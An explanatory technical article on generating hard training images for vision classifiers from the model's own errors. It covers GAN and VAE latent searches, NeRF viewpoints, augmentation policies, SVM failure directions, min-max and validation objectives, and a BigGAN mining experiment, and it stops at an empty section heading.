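# Generating hard training images from a model's own errors: GAN and VAE latent spaces, NeRF, augmentation policies and SVM failure detection

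## Closed-loop generation of hard training data

Closed-loop generation of hard training data is a way of making artificial images to train a vision model, using the model's own errors to choose which images to make next. A program makes labelled images, the model classifies them, and an automatic search changes the program's settings until it produces images that the model gets wrong. The model then trains on those images. The argument for this approach is that a model should train on the examples it does badly on. Researchers developed many of these methods between about 2018 and 2022, using several very different kinds of image generator, and later extended the idea to generators that work from written prompts.

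### A classifier, its loss and a gradient

*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (Yeo, Atanov and colleagues, 2024) uses a small version of a camera-trap task, in which a classifier labels photographs that an unattended camera takes when an animal walks past. The classifier chooses among seven labels (cattle, elephant, impala, zebra, giraffe, dik-dik, or background with no animal), and the test photographs come from two camera locations that are not in the training data. Extra training data is desirable because the classifier may have learned to recognize zebras partly by the grass behind them, and the grass is different at other locations. Such a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

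The classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that takes in pixels and returns a probability for each of the seven answers. Its loss on a photograph is a number that measures how wrong it was. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct answer. For a giraffe photograph, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier assigns "giraffe" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it assigns 0.1. A hard example is one with a high loss.

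The gradient of a classifier's loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every weight a small step against its slope. The same calculation works for the pixels of an image and, if a program computes those pixels smoothly from some settings, for the settings too. Keeping the weights fixed and moving the pixels or settings in the direction that raises the loss can therefore find images that the classifier gets wrong.

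### One turn of the loop

A generator, in the broad sense needed here, is anything that turns a setting into a training image. Write $G(s, y)$ for the picture of animal $y$ at setting $s$. The setting might be a camera angle, a sentence, or a long list of numbers with no names. The settings that the search may choose among form the search space, and the classifier whose errors steer the search is the target model. One turn then goes like this:

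1. The generator produces a giraffe at a random setting. Say it stands side-on in full daylight.
2. The target model gives "giraffe" a probability of 0.95. The loss is 0.05, so there is little to learn from this picture.
3. The search works out which small change of setting would raise the loss most (dimmer light, perhaps, and more of the animal behind a bush) and makes that change.
4. The generator produces the giraffe again, and the probability drops to 0.6. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the loss is high enough or the computing budget runs out.
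5. The final picture joins the training set under the label "giraffe", with others found in the same way, and the target model trains on the mixture.

The next turn starts from the new weights, since a giraffe that defeated the old model may not defeat the retrained one. In symbols, steps 1 to 4 look for

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s \in S} \; L\big(f_w(G(s,y)),\, y\big)$$

where $S$ is the search space, $L$ the loss and $f_w$ the target model with its weights $w$ held fixed. Step 5 then changes $w$ to bring the loss on those pictures down.

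This procedure needs no human annotator because the label is chosen before the image is generated. That saves annotation costs, but the image can fail to match its label. For example, the search may reach a setting at which the generator produces an empty savanna for the label "giraffe". The classifier's loss for "giraffe" rises sharply, so the image qualifies as a hard example, and retraining on it trains the classifier to label bare grass as a giraffe. An image that still shows what its label describes has the property called label preservation. A common safeguard is to limit how far the search can go.

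Open-loop generation leaves out steps 2 to 4. A developer fixes the settings beforehand, by hand or at random, and could make the whole batch before the classifier exists. Yeo and colleagues use "open-loop" for methods that alter a generator's input by a preset recipe and for methods that feed preset or machine-written prompts to a text-to-image diffusion model (a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the prompt remains). Open-loop data takes fewer resources to produce, and one batch can serve any number of classifiers. But somebody has to guess what the test data will look like, and nothing steers the batch away from pictures that the model already handles. Closing the loop deals with the second problem but not, by itself, the first. A high loss doesn't show that such a picture will ever turn up at the waterhole, so a hard example isn't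 always useful.

### The generators, and a tool for diagnosis

**GAN.** A generative adversarial network is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real training data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) analysed an idealised version in which training ends with generated images distributed exactly like real ones and the discriminator giving every image a probability of one half. In practice, the generator can map many codes to the same image, which reduces diversity. After training, only the generator is needed to produce images. In a class-conditional GAN, it also takes a label, so it can generate images of a chosen class, such as zebras. "Adversarial" refers to the contest between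 the generator and the discriminator, which scores realism. The target model of the closed loop is a separate network that plays no part in training the GAN.

**VAE.** A variational autoencoder also turns latent codes into images, but it learns the way back too. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe two coupled networks, an encoder that takes an image and returns a small cloud of likely codes for it, and a decoder that takes a code and returns an image. (Their own earlier paper, *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), introduced the design.) Training pushes up the quantity

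$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

in which $x$ is the image, $z$ the code and $q(z|x)$ the encoder's cloud. The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the original image. The second penalises clouds that stray from a reference distribution $p(z)$, typically a bell curve centred on zero. Because of that penalty, distance from the centre means something, and "all codes within a certain radius" becomes a sensible set to search. Kingma and Welling add that GAN images tend to look better, while a VAE covers the range of the data more fully.

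**NeRF.** A neural radiance field stores one motionless scene in the weights of a network. In *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020), the network takes five numbers, three for a point in space and two for a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the renderer sends a ray from the camera through it, samples points along the ray and adds up their colours, giving more weight to points that are dense and have little in front of them. Training needs only photographs with known camera positions, and it minimises the squared difference between rendered and real pixels. The trained network can then render the scene from new viewpoints. Each scene needs its own network, so a NeRF of one giraffe cannot produce a different giraffe, and the giraffe must stay still while it is photographed. The adjustable setting is the position and angle of the camera.

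An **augmentation policy** is a recipe for altering existing photographs to make new training images. Mirroring a photograph of a zebra gives a new image that is still of a zebra, but mirroring ruins handwritten digits, so whether an operation preserves the label depends on the data. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) defines policies in a form that a computer can search. Each policy has five units, and each unit is two operations in a fixed order, each with a probability and a strength. One unit found for photographs of house numbers slants the image sideways with probability 0.9 at strength 7 out of 10, then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. Training applies one of the five units, picked at random, to each image. With 16 operations, 10 strengths and 11 probabilities to choose from, there are about $2.9 \times 10^{32}$ possible policies.

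A **support vector machine** (SVM), in its basic form, is a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, leaving the widest possible gap to the nearest points on either side. The direction perpendicular to the boundary leads from one group to the other. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used this direction to diagnose a model's errors. For each class, they represented photographs from outside the training set as points and fitted an SVM to separate those the model got right from those it got wrong. For giraffes, the direction might run from daylight towards night. A failure mode is a group of inputs that share a feature and on which the model errs more than elsewhere. The SVM does not generate images itself, but a caption describing the failure mode can serve as the prompt for a generator.

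### Two older ideas

Choosing hard cases is a much older practice than generating them. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace it to the mid-1990s, when Sung and Poggio trained a face detector by repeatedly adding to its training data the background patches it had mistaken for faces. Detectors need this because background regions can outnumber objects by as much as 100,000 to one, and most of them are easy to classify. In the 2016 version, the detector computes its loss on all of the roughly 4,000 candidate regions in two images, drops near-duplicates, and updates its weights on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. With one of the two networks tested, this raised mean average precision (a standard score for detectors) by 2.4 points on a 2007 benchmark, compared with the earlier rule of thumb for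 picking regions.

That evidence supports training on high-loss examples, but it comes from a setting where every candidate was part of a real photograph and had a label from human annotation. Mining can also select only from existing images. If nobody has photographed a zebra at night in the rain, sorting by loss will not supply one. A generator might, but without the same assurance that the image is realistic and the label is correct.

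The other ancestor is adversarial training. Very small changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier fail, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

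The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that most increases the loss, within an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, commonly all changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed small amount. It repeatedly takes a step up the gradient and moves the result back into the set if it has left. The outer part trains the weights on the changed images. Replacing $x+\delta$ with $G(s,y)$ gives the closed loop.

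The generator changes which alterations to an image are allowed. Nightfall alters most pixels in a photograph by a lot, so any small pixel limit excludes it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, argue that many real-world changes are nearly impossible to write down as equations, so they use a VAE to learn the allowed set from examples. A small pixel limit keeps the label correct, because a change that nobody can see cannot turn a giraffe into an elephant. With a generator, the researcher has to find another way to keep the label correct.

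### A looser family than it sounds

In 2024, Yeo and colleagues described these methods together as closed-loop generators, which control the latent space of a GAN or a VAE, a NeRF, or a space of hand-made augmentations to produce data that maximises the target model's loss. They list the SVM method as similar, and their own method searches the prompts of a diffusion model. The grouping is useful, but only two of the five earlier papers they cite for it strictly maximise the loss on generated images.

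The VAE method of Wong and Kolter fits the closed-loop pattern well. It searches for the worst case within the learned set, and the model trains on the result. The NeRF method fits only partly. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searches for camera positions with a high loss but doesn't train on them, and lists the lack of a defence as a limitation. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) added the training step. The GAN method in *This Dataset Does Not Exist* (Besnier, Jain and colleagues, 2019) deliberately departs from the pattern by lowering the score of whichever class the classifier currently predicts. This makes the image harder while the prediction is right and easier once it is wrong, which keeps the search away from images too hard to learn from.

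*AutoAugment* (Cubuk and colleagues) rewards a policy for the accuracy that a small network reaches on separate validation images after training with it. This is nearly the opposite of rewarding high training loss, since a policy that made every picture unreadable would score very poorly. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which came a year later, does reward high training loss. Jain and colleagues generate images from captions derived from the model's mistakes on existing photographs, without maximising any loss over the generated images. An improvement from *AutoAugment*, for example, is therefore good evidence that feedback helps, but hardly any evidence for training on high-loss examples.

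The methods also differ in how they use feedback to choose settings. If every step from the settings to the loss is differentiable, the search can follow the gradient. Otherwise, or if computing the gradient would take too much memory, the search has to try different settings and compare their scores.

| Generator or tool | What is searched | How feedback reaches it | Representative paper |
|---|---|---|---|
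| GAN | Latent code | Gradient, back through the classifier and the GAN | Besnier and colleagues |
| VAE | Latent codes within a set radius, applied to a real image | Gradient, back through the classifier and the decoder | Wong and Kolter |
| NeRF | Six numbers for the camera's position and angle | Losses of sampled views, with no gradient through the renderer | Dong and colleagues |
| Augmentation policy | Choice and strength of image operations | Reinforcement learning, with the training loss as reward | Zhang and colleagues |
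| SVM | Direction that separates right from wrong answers, then captions along it | Right and wrong answers on existing photographs | Jain and colleagues |
| Diffusion model | Numerical form of the text prompt | Gradient, back through the classifier and the denoising steps | Yeo and colleagues |

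## Hard examples and useful examples

The loop above searches for the settings that produce the highest loss, so it finds hard examples by construction. Some methods in the same family instead score settings by how well a model performs on real photographs after training on the generator's output. This validation objective comes closer to finding useful examples, but it needs more information and usually far more computing.

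### Two objectives

Loss maximisation is the adversarial training formula with generated images in place of altered photographs:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{s\in S}\;L\big(f_w(G(s,y)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The search finds the setting with the highest loss for each label, and training then adjusts the weights to make the average of those worst losses as low as possible. This is a min-max problem because the search maximizes the same quantity that training minimizes.

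Many methods search for a distribution of settings, $p_\psi$, where $\psi$ is the set of numbers that describe it (for example, the centre and spread of a bell curve over camera angles). *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Without this reward, the search could settle on a single hard viewpoint for each object, and the classifier could learn to handle little beyond that viewpoint.

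The validation objective needs a validation set, a collection of labelled images that the model does not train on and that stand in for the images it will meet in use. Ge, Behl and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Sim*, set this objective for a NeRF:

$$\min_{\psi}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\hat w(\psi)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat w(\psi)\in\arg\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\psi}\, L\big(f_w(G(s,y)),\,y\big)$$

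The right-hand part trains a model by finding the weights $\hat w(\psi)$ that give the lowest loss on images whose settings come from $p_\psi$. The left-hand part then chooses $\psi$ to minimise the trained model's loss on the validation set. This is called bilevel optimisation because one minimisation depends on the solution to another.

Under the validation objective, the generator and the classifier are optimised for the same goal. The timing also differs from loss maximisation, which uses the loss on an image before the model has trained on it. The validation objective measures the effect of that training.

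The validation objective takes a lot of computing to evaluate because it depends on the result of training. The simplest method is to train a model for every candidate $\psi$. *AutoAugment* does roughly this with small models. Zhang and colleagues report that their loss-maximising version, which gets its score from the training already under way, needed about 12 times less computing on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark. Computing an exact gradient would require going back through every step of training. Ge and colleagues approximate it as a product of three factors: how a change in $\psi$ alters the training gradient, the inverse of the training loss's curvature matrix, and the slope of the validation loss.

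ViewFool, *Adversarial AutoAugment* and the learned perturbation sets of Wong and Kolter maximise loss, while *AutoAugment* and *Neural-Sim* optimise validation performance. The GAN search of Besnier and colleagues and the SVM method fit neither description exactly. Yeo and colleagues use a hybrid method that maximises loss and adds a reward for resembling the target images. They describe those images with a phrase such as "fog" or with about 100 unlabelled photographs. This reward adds information about the model's intended use without computing the effect of training on the generated images.

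### Fog and a fallen camera

An invented example shows how much the two objectives can differ. Suppose the animal classifier will be given three kinds of photograph. Most are clean, a fifth are foggy, and one in a thousand is upside-down because an elephant has knocked the camera over. There is time to generate and train on only one kind, and doing so doesn't change the loss on the other two.

| Kind of image | Share of use | Loss now | Loss after training on that kind | Fall in average loss |
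|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.9% | 0.1 | 0 at best | 0.08 at most |
| Foggy | 20% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Upside-down | 0.1% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

The average loss starts at about 0.283. Loss maximisation selects the upside-down images because their loss, 3.0, is the highest in the column. Training on them lowers their loss by 2.0, but the average falls by only $0.001 \times 2.0 = 0.002$. The validation objective selects fog, and the average falls by $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, sixty times as much.

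The effect of training on the average loss depends on each kind of image's share of use multiplied by the drop in its loss. Loss maximisation measures neither, but it does measure the current loss, which limits the possible drop because loss can't go below zero. Clean images are a poor choice here, even though they make up 79.9% of use, because a perfect score on all of them would lower the average by less than training on fog does. It therefore makes sense to avoid easy examples, which have little loss left to remove, but it doesn't follow that training removes the most loss from the hardest ones.

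Loss maximisation's choice of upside-down images is also not a mistake if the aim is to reduce the worst loss. Training on them cuts the worst of the three losses from 3.0 to 1.0, while training on fog leaves it at 3.0. A developer who has no idea what the shares will be, or for whom a mistake on a rare image would be disastrous, might reasonably prefer that. Upside-down images would have to reach 6% of use, with fog still at 20%, before training on them helped the average as much as training on fog. After the first round, fog and upside-down images would be tied at 1.0, so loss maximisation may eventually select fog. It won't if the rare images stay hard however long the model trains on them, as mislabelled images tend to.

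### Four premises

"The model does badly on these images, so it should train on them" is therefore an argument with some steps missing. It needs four premises:

1. The generator can reach the model's real errors. If the model fails on fog and the search space contains only camera angles, no amount of searching will find the fog.
2. The label survives the search, so that an image generated as a giraffe still shows a giraffe and no other labelled animal.
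3. The examples resemble what the model will meet in use.
4. Training on them lowers the loss on that kind of image in use, without raising it elsewhere by as much or more.

Satisfying premise 1 can make premises 2 and 3 harder to satisfy. Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property makes part of premise 1 precise. Given a photograph and a real altered version of it, such as the same room under different lamps, the property requires the search space to contain an image within a small distance of the altered version. A search space containing every possible image would satisfy this perfectly but would be useless for premises 2 and 3. Wong and Kolter also define sufficient likelihood, which requires real alterations to have a high probability when settings are drawn at random, and they connect it with cases where average performance matters more than the worst case. A search for the highest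 loss does not take these probabilities into account, so a one-in-a-million setting counts as much as a common one if both are in the allowed set.

Yeo and colleagues encountered problems with premises 2 and 3. On the camera-trap task, maximising the usual loss could make the diffusion model add an elephant next to the giraffe, which raises the loss for "giraffe". On a bird task, prompts that only maximised the loss produced images that fooled the classifier but looked unlike the target photographs, and Yeo and colleagues judged them not useful for adapting it.

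The validation objective tests premises 3 and 4 directly, and premise 2 indirectly, because training on wrong labels usually makes validation performance worse. It still depends on premise 1. It also replaces the guess about the search space with a guess about the validation set. If that set has no foggy photographs, the objective gives no reason to choose fog.

### What the theory of worst cases guarantees

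Min-max training has a body of theory behind it, called distributionally robust optimisation, and this theory is the best formal argument for training on hard examples without knowing what use will look like. Instead of minimising the average loss on the distribution $P_0$ that supplied the training data, it minimises the average loss on the worst distribution in a neighbourhood of $P_0$. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, define the neighbourhood this way:

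$$\min_{w}\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,L\big(f_w(x),y\big)$$

Here "sup" means the maximum. $W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between images. The cost of moving probability from $x_0$ to $x$ is $c(x,x_0)$, for example the squared distance between their pixel values. The budget $\rho$ limits only the average cost, so the worst distribution may change a few photographs a great deal and leave most unchanged. Standard adversarial training instead sets a separate limit for each photograph.

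For a deep network this problem is intractable at an arbitrary budget, so Sinha and colleagues replace the budget with a price, $\gamma$. The model trains on

$$\phi_\gamma(w;x_0,y)=\sup_{x}\big\{L(f_w(x),y)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\big\}$$

which is the highest loss that a changed image can reach after paying $\gamma$ for each unit of change. The price makes the search easier as well as shorter. As a function of the image, the loss may curve upwards in places, giving many separate peaks, but if it is smooth there is a limit to how sharply it curves. The penalty curves downwards. When $\gamma$ is above that limit, the downward curve wins everywhere, only one peak is left, and simple gradient ascent finds it.

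The guarantee is an upper bound. With high probability over the draw of $n$ training examples,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{P}[L]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(w;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon_n$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. So if the images in use come from some distribution within distance $\rho$ of the training distribution, even one that nobody has seen, the average loss on them will not exceed the right-hand side.

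This result is quite narrow. The bound assumes that the loss has a maximum value, and computing it efficiently requires the loss to be smooth in the image. Networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs, which puts a kink in the function) don't meet the smoothness condition. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst case for these networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. They used smoother units instead. On MNIST, a benchmark of small handwritten digits, the search had a single peak for 98% of training images at the penalty they chose for changing an image, and the model kept at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test digits. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual. They warn that the bound may be too large for practical use where security is critical, and their plots of it leave out $\varepsilon_n$. When the penalty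 is low enough to allow large changes, the method becomes a heuristic, like the competing methods, and does worse than they do against large attacks.

Fog, like nightfall, changes pixels a lot, so it needs either a large $\rho$, which makes the bound loose, or a low $\gamma$, which removes the single peak. Premise 3 remains as the condition that the data met in use lie within $\rho$, which no theorem can check for a camera that hasn't been installed yet. The theory removes Premise 2 only formally, by setting the cost of changing a label to infinity. This keeps the label "giraffe" on an image but doesn't ensure that the image still shows a giraffe.

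Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, try to avoid the problem with pixel distance by measuring the distance between images' features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes its answer. Adding colour to a grey digit changes many pixels but, they hope, few features. The procedure trains the classifier for a while, then copies training images and changes each copy's pixels to increase the loss minus $\gamma$ times a penalty, which is half the squared feature distance. It adds the copies to the training set under their old labels and repeats. Because later rounds can start from earlier copies, the images can drift far from the originals.

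They prove two things about it. For a smooth loss and a high enough price, the features of a generated image are close to the result of one Newton step, a step that uses the loss's curvature as well as its slope. And the min-max loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

$$\phi_\gamma \approx L+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big\|\theta_y-\sum_j p_j\theta_j\Big\|^2$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $j$, $p_j$ is the probability that the classifier gives to that class, and $y$ is the true class. The penalty is small when the classifier is confident and correct, so it works as regularisation, which restrains the weights to discourage overfitting. Both theorems assume that every list of feature values belongs to some image, which is false for any network whose last hidden layer outputs only non-negative numbers. More importantly, the theorems describe how the procedure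 affects training and don't limit the error in an unseen domain, so evidence about that error has to come from experiments.

Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other sets. Compared with ordinary training, their method improved accuracy on photographed house numbers, digits over coloured backgrounds and computer-generated digits at every value of $\gamma$ they tried. Measuring distance in features worked better than measuring it in pixels. Accuracy fell on the fourth set, USPS, which contains scanned handwritten digits and is the most like MNIST. They explain that a search for the worst case never explores images so close to the ones it started from. Premise 4 therefore fails here, and whether that matters depends on the shares. Ordinary training would have been better for a post office, which mostly reads digits like those in USPS.

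They also tested the method on rendered street scenes, where the task is to label every pixel. It mostly helped when the model was applied to a new town or new weather. The clearest gains came when all the training images were of night, because this gave the model an obvious weakness for the search to find.

### How the feedback reaches the settings

A method with any objective has to work out how to change the settings. For loss maximisation, let $\ell(s)$ be the target model's loss on the image from setting $s$, and let $J(\psi)$ be the average of $\ell(s)$ when $s$ is drawn from $p_\psi$. The search needs the gradient of $J$, which the methods estimate in three ways.

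Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, can continue from the classifier into the generator. If $s=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise, the gradient for the centre $\mu$ is

$$\nabla_\mu J=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial s}\right]$$

or, in words, how the loss responds to each pixel multiplied by how each pixel responds to the setting. One sample is often enough. The estimate is unbiased (its average over many samples is the true gradient) and usually has little noise, and He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, still describe it as the recommended default for continuous settings.

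It requires every stage to be differentiable and the computer to hold the intermediate results of the whole generator in memory. A NeRF needs a lot of memory for this because it samples many points for every pixel. Even after Ge and colleagues reordered the computation to save memory, a 32 by 32 pixel image did not fit on the graphics card they mention, so they had to process images in patches.

Discrete settings are also difficult, because there is no small step from "rotate" to "invert colours". Ge and colleagues divide camera angles into bins and replace the choice of bin with a smooth approximation, whose "temperature" controls how close it is to a discrete choice. Lowering the temperature reduces bias but can add noise. He and Wu's newer estimator keeps the choice discrete and is exact when the loss is a low-degree polynomial, but it still requires the derivative of every step after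 the choice.

REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, does without derivatives of the generator and the classifier altogether. It uses the fact that $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla_\psi J=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\psi}\big[\ell(s)\,\nabla_\psi\log p_\psi(s)\big]$$

The search samples settings, measures the loss at each one, and makes each setting more probable in proportion to its loss. Over many samples, settings with higher losses become more probable and the others less so. *Adversarial AutoAugment* uses this method because it works for discrete choices and operations with no derivative.

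REINFORCE gives noisy estimates of the slope. Suppose a policy blurs a photograph with probability 0.5 and otherwise rotates it. If the loss is 2.1 after blurring and 1.9 after rotating, the true slope with respect to the probability of blurring is 0.2. From a single draw, REINFORCE estimates $2.1/0.5=4.2$ if the policy blurred and $-1.9/0.5=-3.8$ if it rotated. These average to 0.2, but a search that uses one draw at a time will move erratically.

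Subtracting a constant baseline from the loss leaves the average unchanged and can remove much of the noise. With a baseline of 2.0, both draws in this example give exactly 0.2. Zhang and colleagues do something similar, averaging each policy's loss over a full pass through the data, then normalising across the policies they are comparing.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such estimators, shows that REINFORCE's noise can grow quickly with the number of dimensions, which is a reason against using it on a long latent code. In one case, where the loss is a sum of $D$ terms, the variance is of order $D^2$. According to the survey, no estimator is always the least noisy. REINFORCE was noisier than backpropagation on simple quadratic functions but could be less noisy on very sharply peaked ones, and a classifier's loss can have sharp peaks.

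Natural evolution strategies start from the same formula as REINFORCE, usually with a bell curve over continuous settings, and correct a fault in it. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the fault with a single setting $z$ drawn from a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. Each sample contributes $\ell(z)(z-\mu)/\sigma^2$ to the gradient for $\mu$. Samples typically lie about $\sigma$ from the centre, so the contribution is proportional to $1/\sigma$. As the search nears a peak, $\sigma$ shrinks, so the steps get bigger and the search overshoots it.

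The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than how much it changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For the mean of a Gaussian, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by $\sigma^2$, leaving $\ell(z)(z-\mu)$, so the steps shrink as the spread does.

The method avoids backpropagation's memory use but takes time, because it still has to generate and classify a batch of images for every step. It suits a search over few settings, such as the six of a camera. *Neural-Sim* and *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* both search the camera settings of a NeRF, which is differentiable. *Neural-Sim* backpropagates in patches to avoid REINFORCE's noise, while the viewpoint method uses natural evolution strategies to avoid storing the rendering computations for a whole image.

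## Searching the latent space of a GAN

A latent code is convenient to search because it is short and every calculation between it and the classifier's loss is differentiable. However, its entries have no assigned meanings, which makes the search hard to restrict. A researcher can rule out a camera angle, but no single entry in the code represents, for example, whether a giraffe has left the frame.

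### What a latent code controls

In a class-conditional GAN, the label determines which animal the image shows, and the latent code determines everything else, such as the pose, the background, the light and the animal's size in the frame. Many GANs take several codes at successive layers, where the early layers set the layout and the later ones add detail.

In *A Mutual Information Perspective on Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models*, Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2025) measured how unequally these codes affect the image in BigBiGAN, a GAN that takes six codes and no class label. For each code, they trained a small network to alter only that code, stopping when the altered images were about equally hard for a second network to match with their originals. The average alteration needed was 0.67 for the first code, 3.63 for the second and 21.22 for the fifth. Altering the sixth by nearly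 600 still made little difference. Small changes to the first code replaced the whole content of the image, so a search that moves every number by a similar amount mostly changes whatever the first layers control.

The search follows the gradient of the loss, which is backpropagated through the classifier to the pixels and then through the generator to the latent code. Changing the pixels directly to raise the loss usually adds speckle-like noise. A good generator rarely produces such noise, so backpropagating through it discards most of that pattern and keeps the changes the generator can make, such as a darker background or a turned head.

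### Mining hard codes

Besnier and colleagues used this gradient to train a classifier that never sees a labelled photograph. Their generator was BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN trained on ImageNet, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. To make one hard image of a gazelle, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw a random code from a bell curve and generate a gazelle from it.
2. Run the current classifier on the image and find the class with the highest score. (Scores are the numbers that the classifier converts into probabilities.)
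3. Move the code a small step in the direction that lowers that score.
4. Rescale the code to the length it had in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then add the final image to the training set under the label "gazelle".

Rescaling keeps the code near the length of those the generator was trained on. Each training code is a vector of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and a vector of many such numbers nearly always has a length close to the square root of their count, or about 11 for 128 numbers. Without rescaling, repeated gradient steps can lead to codes unlike any used in training. Rescaling doesn't limit changes in direction, however, and nothing in the procedure checks that the result still shows a gazelle. Besnier and colleagues assume that the generator is good enough for a person to agree with the label.

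Step 2 distinguishes the method from loss maximisation, which would always lower the score for "gazelle". Suppose, ignoring the other classes, that the scores are 4 for gazelle, 1 for red fox and 0 for labrador. The loss is 0.07. Lowering the top score to 2, with the others unchanged, raises the loss to 0.41, which makes the image harder. Now suppose that the classifier is wrong, with scores of 1 for gazelle, 3 for red fox and 0 for labrador. The loss is 2.17. Lowering the top score, now the fox's, to 1.5 cuts the loss to 1.10, so the same step makes the image easier.

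The method avoids images that are too hard to learn from because the search favours images on which the leading classes have similar scores. If two classes tie and the rest are negligible, the loss is 0.69, which is a rough upper limit. The rule may also give some protection against wrong labels. If the generator produces an image of a fox under the label "gazelle", a competent classifier will predict "fox", and the next step will make the image less like a fox, whereas maximising the loss would make it more like one.

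Mined images can enter the training set in two ways. In the fixed-size version, the classifier trains for one pass (an epoch) on a batch of random images, the search mines a new batch against it, and the two steps alternate until the set holds 13,000 images. A new classifier then trains on the whole set. The mined images were therefore hard for earlier, partly trained classifiers and may not be hard for the final one. In the other version, the same classifier trains throughout, and the procedure replaces half of the 13,000 images after every epoch. When mining is on, half of the replacements are mined and the rest are random.

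### The ten-class experiment

The classifiers learned ten ImageNet classes, among them gazelle, red fox, goldfish and fire truck, and the test set was 500 real photographs, 50 for each class. Besnier and colleagues also tried a third technique besides mining and refreshing. Their classifier rescales its internal values using averages recorded during training, and those averages come from generated images. Passing unlabelled real photographs through the finished classifier updates the averages without changing the weights. They report the accuracy of every combination:

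| Other techniques in use | Without mining | With mining | Gain from mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 73.6% | 3.0 |
| Updated averages | 76.4% | 78.2% | 1.8 |
| Refreshing half the images each epoch | 78.6% | 81.8% | 3.2 |
| Refreshing and updated averages | 84.2% | 85.6% | 1.4 |

Mining raises accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, or 7 to 16 of the 500 test photographs. On a test of this size, the standard error is 2.0 points for an accuracy near 70% and 1.6 points for one near 85%. Both classifiers in each comparison are tested on the same photographs, which cancels part of that error, and all four gains are positive. But the four comparisons share one test set, so they are not independent, and there is only one accuracy for each combination, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Mining probably helped a little, but the experiment is too small to determine how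 much or to rule out that it had no effect.

Refreshing the images adds 7.4 to 8.2 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance, and it needs no information about the classifier's errors. Over 150 epochs it supplies nearly a million different images instead of 13,000, and Besnier and colleagues attribute the weakness of generated training data to its lack of diversity. Replacing only a tenth of the images each time gave most of the benefit, and replacing more than half added almost nothing more.

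The highest accuracy also came without mining. A classifier trained for ten times as long, on nearly 10 million generated images with refreshing and updated averages, reached 88.8%. One trained on about 13,000 real photographs, for a tenth of the epochs, reached 88.4%, a difference of two test images. Open-loop generation, with enough fresh samples, therefore matched real data on this small task. But BigGAN had itself learned from real ImageNet photographs, so the result doesn't mean that a classifier can do without them.

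The comparison also fixes the number of training images but not the amount of computation. Each mining step needs a forward and backward pass through both networks, and the same computation could have generated several more random images.

### Changing the style and keeping the label

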